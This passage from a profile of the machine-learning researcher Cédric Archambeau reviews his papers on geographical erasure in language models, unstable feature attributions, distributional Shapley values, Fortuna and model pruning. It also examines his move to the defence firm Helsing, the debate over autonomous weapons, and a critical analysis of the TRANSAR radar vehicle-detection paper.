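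GPT-2, for instance, made "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, on 955 wordings of the prompt. All ten erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, while 105 countries were not erased by any model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

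The training data probably explain much of this. GPT-NeoX had an erasure of 0.46 measured against population, but only 0.08 measured against how often each country appears in the Pile, its training text. The Pile also scored 0.46 against population, so the model largely reproduced the proportions in its data. Schwöbel and colleagues described this as a strong correlation but did not claim to have proved the cause, which would require training models on different data.

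They then trained the smallest GPT-2 further to minimise the erasure measure. They made five passes over the prompts and changed only the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Erasure became small on prompts held back from training, including those with new pronouns, but fell less when the verb was new. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 5%, a small loss of general ability.

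This shows that the model learned better proportions for sentences about where people live. The experiment didn't test whether the model would also write more about Nigeria or Uganda, or write about them more accurately. The figures for English speakers are also weak because many are self-reported and they are missing for much of central Africa. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone proposing a measure of erasure should state explicitly what output would be better and why. For the 2023 measure, the better output mentions countries in proportion to their English speakers. Using total population instead would also be defensible and could produce a different list.

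The ten models are now old, but newer work has found similar imbalances. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia were under-represented relative to their population in a large set of captioned images, which fits the training-data explanation. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recall facts about the Global North well but often omit or invent facts about other regions.

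*Location Not Found* (2026) found that, among places that share a language, a place's representation by a model follows the logarithm of its population more closely than the population itself. The logarithm explained 41% of the variation, while population explained 14%. A place with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 points higher in representation. This pattern would leave populous countries like Nigeria and Pakistan underrepresented, but it wouldn't explain the erasure of a country as small as Eswatini.

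The size of the bias also varies between models. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on questions that made them choose between regions without a good reason to prefer one. Bias scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5, the most biased, to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least biased.

### Explanations that change with the random seed

Feature attribution explains a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a text classifier, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each token. SHAP, a widely used alternative, compares the outputs when different tokens are present or missing.

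Researchers often check such scores by deleting tokens from the highest score down and counting how many deletions it takes to change the prediction. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) asked whether the scores are also stable. They tested four pretrained language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on each of four datasets, for 16 cases in total. The datasets were financial headlines, two sets of film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession.

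In one test, Zafar and colleagues trained two copies of each classifier that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the language model. The copies agreed on most predictions, and the researchers used only the texts on which the copies agreed. For each text, they took the top-scoring quarter of the tokens from each copy, then divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. In a text of 20 tokens, each set has five. If four are the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%.

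In the other test, they compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random values. Explanations that reflect what a classifier has learned should differ much more between these two.

| Average overlap | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla saliency (gradient) | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients (gradient) | 56% | 50% |
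| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the gradient methods, a trained classifier's explanations were almost as similar to an untrained classifier's as to its twin's. SHAP distinguished trained from untrained classifiers, but its explanations for the twins still differed noticeably.

A good score on the usual deletion check is weak evidence that an explanation reflects what the model learned. For BERT on single sentences from film reviews, deleting tokens in SHAP's order changed a trained classifier's prediction after 22% of the tokens were removed, compared with 61% for random order. But SHAP's order also needed only about half as many deletions as random order on the untrained classifier, which had learned nothing about reviews. The "untrained" classifiers, however, kept their pretrained language models, so they already contained a lot of information about words.

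Zafar and colleagues suggested redundancy in the text as a possible cause of the disagreement between the twins. A favourable review may contain several words of praise, and two classifiers can rely on different ones. Each explanation could then be right about its own model, but neither would reliably explain why the review is favourable. In practice, a company could retrain a model, make the same decision about a customer and give different reasons for it.

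This result has held up in other fields. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that classifiers from separate training runs agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed little. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used five models for each online course and found that changing a model's random seed altered the importance scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed.

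The tests have also become stricter. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trained 200 copies of a text classifier instead of two, and compared only copies of similar accuracy on texts they all classified the same way. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) proposed a way to separate the model's influence from the attribution method's bias toward certain kinds of words or positions in a sentence.

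### Shapley values, from single numbers to distributions

SHAP is an application of the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It treats a model's M features as players and its output as their joint winnings. The value of feature i is the average change in the output when i joins a set S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

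With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so software has to approximate the sum.

AWS offers SHAP to customers through SageMaker Clarify, a tool it launched in December 2020 for detecting bias and explaining predictions. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, but Archambeau is not among the paper's 21 authors. The evidence for his connection to Clarify is a patent, *Global explanations of machine learning model predictions for input containing text attributes* (Archambeau, Das and colleagues, 2024). It covers a method that groups related tokens, scores each group's influence on individual predictions and combines the scores to explain many predictions at once. All ten of his co-inventors, including Donini, Zafar and Kenthapadi, co-wrote the Clarify paper. This overlap makes a link to the product plausible but does not show what, if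 anything, he contributed to it.

The average in the Shapley value can hide important effects. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, a paper with Archambeau and Matthias Seeger, replaced it with a full distribution of the changes. Their simplest example is a model with two features that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. If feature 1 joins when nothing is present, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it joins when feature 2 is already there, the output falls from 1 to 0. Both cases have equal weight, so the Shapley value is

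½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

This suggests that feature 1 is irrelevant, although it flips the output every time. Its distributional value is +1 or −1, each with probability ½, so the probability that it changes the output is 1.

Most classifiers output probabilities instead of a definite 0 or 1. The method treats the answer as if it were decided by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with "yes" if the number falls below the model's probability. It uses the same number with and without the feature. If the feature raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, the answer changes only when the number lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which has a probability of 0.3. With separate numbers, a feature with no effect could appear to change a 50:50 prediction half the time.

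With more than two classes, the result is the probability that a feature moves the prediction from one particular class to another. Averaging the distribution gives back the ordinary Shapley values, so the method loses no information. On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, the two approaches ranked the features differently for around 80% of the training examples. In about a third of those, they disagreed on the most important feature.

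Franceschi and colleagues also compared how GPT-2 completed sentences such as "He works as a" and "She works as a" when limited to about 100 options. Changing the subject from male to female changed the occupation with probability 0.80 in the small model and 0.46 in the larger GPT-2 XL. The biggest shift in the small model was from "pilot" to "nurse", with a probability of 0.29. An ordinary score for "nurse" would show that it became more likely, but not which occupations it replaced.

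The method still involves a huge number of feature combinations, and the user must still decide what a "missing" feature means, for instance a black pixel or an average one. It also does not remove the instability that Zafar and colleagues found, because the distribution describes one model's output and not the differences between separately trained models. Around the same time, *Probabilistic Shapley Value Modeling and Inference* (2024) also argued that explanations should use the whole distribution instead of a single estimate.

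### Fortuna

A distribution over outputs is useful only if its probabilities are realistic, and neural networks are often overconfident. *Fortuna* (Detommaso, Gasparin, Donini, Seeger, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Archambeau, 2023) presents an open-source library for correcting this. For a model that is already trained, Fortuna can rescale the probabilities or apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It can also train a new network with approximate Bayesian methods, including variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which both appear in Archambeau's London work. On the image data set CIFAR-10, the default settings cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.0069 to 0.0036, but required a second round of training as long as the first. The results table appears to contain a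 copying error, since Fortuna's three scores on Fashion MNIST are identical to those of standard training on MNIST. A newer library, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), cites Fortuna as earlier work.

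## The move to Helsing and its radar-image research

Archambeau had moved from Amazon to Helsing by the end of 2023, since the paper on geographical erasure published that year lists him there. The exact date and his first job title are unconfirmed. In a 2024 list of senior staff taken from Helsing's website, Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, called him director of AI, with a focus on land operations. Sifted placed him in the team of Antoine Bordes, who joined Helsing in 2023 after nine years at Meta, where he had helped run the AI research laboratory. There is no confirmation that Archambeau still has the same title in late 2026, or that he has a role in Area 9, a research unit Helsing announced that year. The University of Oxford's Department of Statistics also lists him on its *Associate Members* page, without dates or duties.

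Michele Donini, his co-author on the fairness and explanation papers, followed him to Helsing. The 2024 paper on distributional values by Franceschi and colleagues lists Archambeau at Helsing in Berlin and Donini still at AWS. Both were at Helsing by October 2024, when the preprint of the tuning monograph by Franceschi and colleagues came out. The monograph's October 2025 edition gives the affiliation "Helsing, Germany" for both. Donini's job there is unconfirmed.

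Several papers listing Archambeau's new affiliation continued his work with Amazon colleagues. One was *Structural Pruning of Pre-trained Language Models via Neural Architecture Search* (Klein, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with four co-authors, all at AWS. It describes how to find parts of a language model that a given task doesn't need. The method treats the choice of parts to remove as a tuning problem with two goals, a low validation error and a small model. The search returns models of different sizes, each the most accurate it found at that size.

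Klein and colleagues avoided a separate training run for each candidate by training one shared network. At each step they updated the full network, its smallest version and a few random versions in between, so that parts of the network could work without the rest. Checking a candidate then took a single pass over the validation data. They also compared four ways of describing what to remove. The most detailed had a yes-or-no switch for every small component, and the simplest had three numbers for the whole network. A simpler description could lead to better models on a reasonable budget, because there were fewer combinations to search.

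### Helsing and the dispute over AI in weapons

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021 to make software that interprets data from battlefield sensors and cameras. The company now also makes strike drones and underwater surveillance systems, according to the encyclopedia article *Helsing (company)*. Helsing announced an autonomous fighter jet, the CA-1 Europa, in September 2025, and an AI upgrade for the Eurofighter and a factory in Plymouth that November, according to press releases on its *Latest News* page. It had about 350 employees in 2024 and more than 1,000 by February 2026, according to a speaker biography, the CDA Institute's *Dr Benjamin Tallis* (2026). Its reported valuation was €4.95 billion in July 2024. Two years later it raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, according to the OECD's *Helsing Raises $1.8 Billion to Expand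 AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

On its website, Helsing describes protecting democratic societies as a civic duty and argues that defence has become a software problem that needs specialist software companies. In Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm*, Bordes named the war in Ukraine as a major reason for joining and warned against taking democracy for granted. In June 2026, as Helsing's chief scientific officer, he returned to the theme in a talk to students at École Polytechnique, a French engineering school. According to the school's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our …* (2026), he stressed technology for European defence and also raised the responsibility of engineers and military personnel. The school itself added the aim of keeping people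 central to decision-making.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published an objection to autonomous weapons in 2021. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action, so the user may not know exactly what, when or where they will strike. The committee argued that this endangers civilians and lets software replace human judgement about life and death. It called for binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

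The objection applies to democracies as much as to other states, so Helsing doesn't answer it by arguing that democracy needs protecting. The objection also doesn't cover every military use of AI. Software that identifies vehicles for an analyst is not an autonomous weapon if a person then decides whether to attack. The disagreement is largely about how much that person actually decides. Someone who checks and approves each target has far more control than someone who launches a drone and lets it choose the target, yet a company could describe either arrangement as having people at the heart of decision-making.

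### How TRANSAR finds small objects

The publication list *Cédric Archambeau* has two entries for 2025, the tuning monograph and a paper on radar images. Only the second was written entirely by Helsing staff. That paper, *SAR Object Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Curriculum-Aware Sampling* (Almalioglu, Kucik and colleagues, 2025), presents TRANSAR, a model that detects small objects in satellite images. Archambeau is the last of its six authors. The organisers of the workshop where it appeared listed it under another title, *Self-supervised Object Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images*.

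Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) creates images from a moving platform, in this case a satellite. The radar sends out pulses and records their echoes along its path. A computer then combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which makes the image much sharper. SAR works at night because it doesn't depend on sunlight, and its signals pass through cloud.

The images are hard to interpret, though. Echoes interfere with one another and leave a grainy pattern called speckle, and a detector can mistake a pylon or another reflective structure for a vehicle. Vehicles are also small in these images, where each pixel represents 0.35 metres. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would cover about 13 by 5 pixels. TRANSAR trains on squares of 512 by 512 pixels, so the car would fill about one part in 4,000 of a square. A model could therefore label nearly every pixel correctly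 by calling everything background, without detecting any cars.

Labelled examples are scarce because marking vehicles takes expert time. The researchers had 134 proprietary images in which SAR analysts had marked vehicles, and 1,028 unlabelled images from the satellite company Capella Space. Each unlabelled image covers a nominal area of 5 by 5 kilometres, for a total of about 25,700 square kilometres.

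Almalioglu and colleagues used the unlabelled images for pretraining. They hid blocks of each image and trained the model to fill in the missing radar intensities, a task from which it can learn the typical patterns of SAR images. Block size made a considerable difference, and a size of 8 worked best. With large blocks the model missed variations in the background, and with very small ones its reconstructions were blurry.

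For the second stage, the researchers replaced the part of the model that reconstructs images with one that detects objects. The analysts had marked each vehicle with a single point. The researchers turned every point into a small Gaussian blob, brightest at the centre, and trained the model to reproduce these blobs. They minimised

L = 0.05 × BCE + 1 × Dice

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures the error in the predicted probability at each pixel. The Dice loss measures how poorly the predicted blobs overlap with the true ones. It ignores correctly predicted background, so it suits images that are almost all background.

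The trained model produces a map of probabilities. The software discards values below 0.5 and treats each remaining peak as an object. If two peaks are very close together, it keeps the stronger one.

The third element is a sampler that changes the mix of training examples over time. Early batches contain many squares with vehicles, so that the model learns what it is looking for. Later batches contain more background, which teaches it to avoid false alarms. The target for class i at epoch t is

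dᵢ(t) = (1 − Cᵢ / C_max)^(α g(t) + (1 − α) h(t))

where Cᵢ is the number of samples in the class and C_max is the number in the largest class. The function g follows a fixed schedule, while h depends on how well the model is doing, for example its current F1 score. The weight α sets the balance between them.

Suppose there are 5 squares with vehicles for every 100 without. The value in brackets is then 0.95 for vehicles and 0 for background, so vehicles dominate at first. When the exponent reaches zero, both targets equal 1 and the classes are balanced. But zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the formula, taken literally, leaves out background completely until then. Almalioglu and colleagues describe a gradual change, so their software presumably treats background differently. Their poster adds to the uncertainty because it describes sampling that starts from the real distribution,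 in which vehicles are rare.

### What the scores mean

Almalioglu and colleagues compared TRANSAR with supervised models, such as UNet-SENet, and with other transformers given the same kind of pretraining. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives all scores as percentages, including mean average precision (mAP), a summary over several thresholds.

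| Model | Pretraining images | mAP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (supervised) | Ordinary colour | 27.80 | 28.90 | 59.20 | 38.84 |
| UNet-SENet (supervised) | None | 32.16 | 35.18 | 38.49 | 36.76 |
| UNet-SENet (supervised) | SAR | 44.52 | 46.10 | 56.10 | 50.61 |
| DPT (transformer) | Ordinary colour | 37.61 | 39.25 | 42.18 | 40.66 |
| DPT (transformer) | SAR | 52.89 | 55.29 | 62.15 | 58.52 |
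| TRANSAR-medium | SAR | 51.17 | 56.72 | 82.06 | 67.08 |
| TRANSAR-large | Ordinary colour | 59.84 | 62.86 | 63.57 | 63.21 |
| TRANSAR-large | SAR | 66.77 | 77.86 | 80.53 | 79.17 |

The largest TRANSAR model found about four-fifths of the vehicles, and roughly 22% of its detections were false. Its F1 score was almost 29 points higher than the best supervised model's and 21 points higher than that of DPT, the next-best model, which has more parameters. Pretraining on SAR images improved every transformer in the comparison, so its benefit doesn't depend on TRANSAR's design.

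The evidence for the design itself is weaker. Without the adaptive sampler, TRANSAR-large scored 61.59, only 3 points above DPT. Almalioglu and colleagues don't make clear whether DPT and the other models were also trained with the sampler. If they weren't, much of TRANSAR's lead may come from the sampler, which could help the other models too.

TRANSAR-large's average precision rises from 60.10 at AP25 to 68.90 at AP50 and 85.45 at AP75, and the scores of every other model compared rise too. This is puzzling because AP75 is normally a stricter test than AP50 and should give a lower score. In most work on object detection, AP50 counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50%, while AP75 requires 75%. Almalioglu and colleagues say that their thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95 but not what they measure. The thresholds can hardly measure overlap, because TRANSAR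 produces points instead of boxes. They might be confidence levels, since there are usually fewer false detections when low-confidence ones are excluded. Without a definition, these figures and the mean of 66.77 cannot be compared with scores from other papers.

Precision, recall and F1 are clearer, but they depend on how close a detection must be to a marked vehicle. The default distance is 45, with no unit given. If the unit is pixels, a detection almost 16 metres from a marked vehicle would count as correct. That is more than three car lengths, though it may be close enough to show that vehicles are present.

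The test set was also small, with about 13 labelled images, because Almalioglu and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and 10% for validation. They give no margin of error. The score of 79.17 also appears in their comparison of samplers and block sizes, which suggests that they tried design choices on the same images that produced the main result. If so, the score is probably somewhat too high.

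The results for DeepLabv3 are also inconsistent. Its best F1 in the main comparison is 38.84, but in a separate analysis of the settings its precision is about 0.318 and its recall is 0.88, which gives an F1 of about 47. The two analyses may have used different test images, and 47 is still far below TRANSAR's score.

Outsiders cannot check these results on the same test because the vehicle labels are private, though they could repeat the pretraining on Capella's public images. The abstract refers to evaluations on "benchmark SAR datasets", but all the detection scores come from the private collection, and the Capella images served only for pretraining. Almalioglu and colleagues call for more public benchmarks and labelled data, and acknowledge that dense urban areas remain difficult. In their city examples, every detection by both TRANSAR and the supervised model is false, because strong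 reflections look like vehicles.

### Civilian and military uses

This weakness matters for the uses that Almalioglu and colleagues put first. They mention urban monitoring and disaster response in their abstract, and add remote monitoring in the poster. A system that marks reflections as vehicles would be a poor guide to city traffic, or to where people might need help after an earthquake. The experiments tested whether the model could find vehicles, but not whether it could do any of these tasks. Finding vehicles has both civilian and military value, and in the introduction they list military surveillance among the established uses of SAR.

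In a paragraph on ethics, the six authors write that the technology "could be repurposed" for military applications. They regard misuse as a risk of SAR in general rather than of TRANSAR in particular, and recommend strict access control and clear rules on use. "Repurposed" is an odd word in a defence company's paper, since the purpose would normally be military. However, the paper doesn't connect TRANSAR to any Helsing product. One appendix mentions settings chosen for "the deployed model" without explaining where or why it was deployed.

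It is unconfirmed whether Archambeau has spoken publicly in his own name about military AI or the risks of AI. The ethics paragraph is a joint statement about one technology, so it doesn't show his personal views on either subject.
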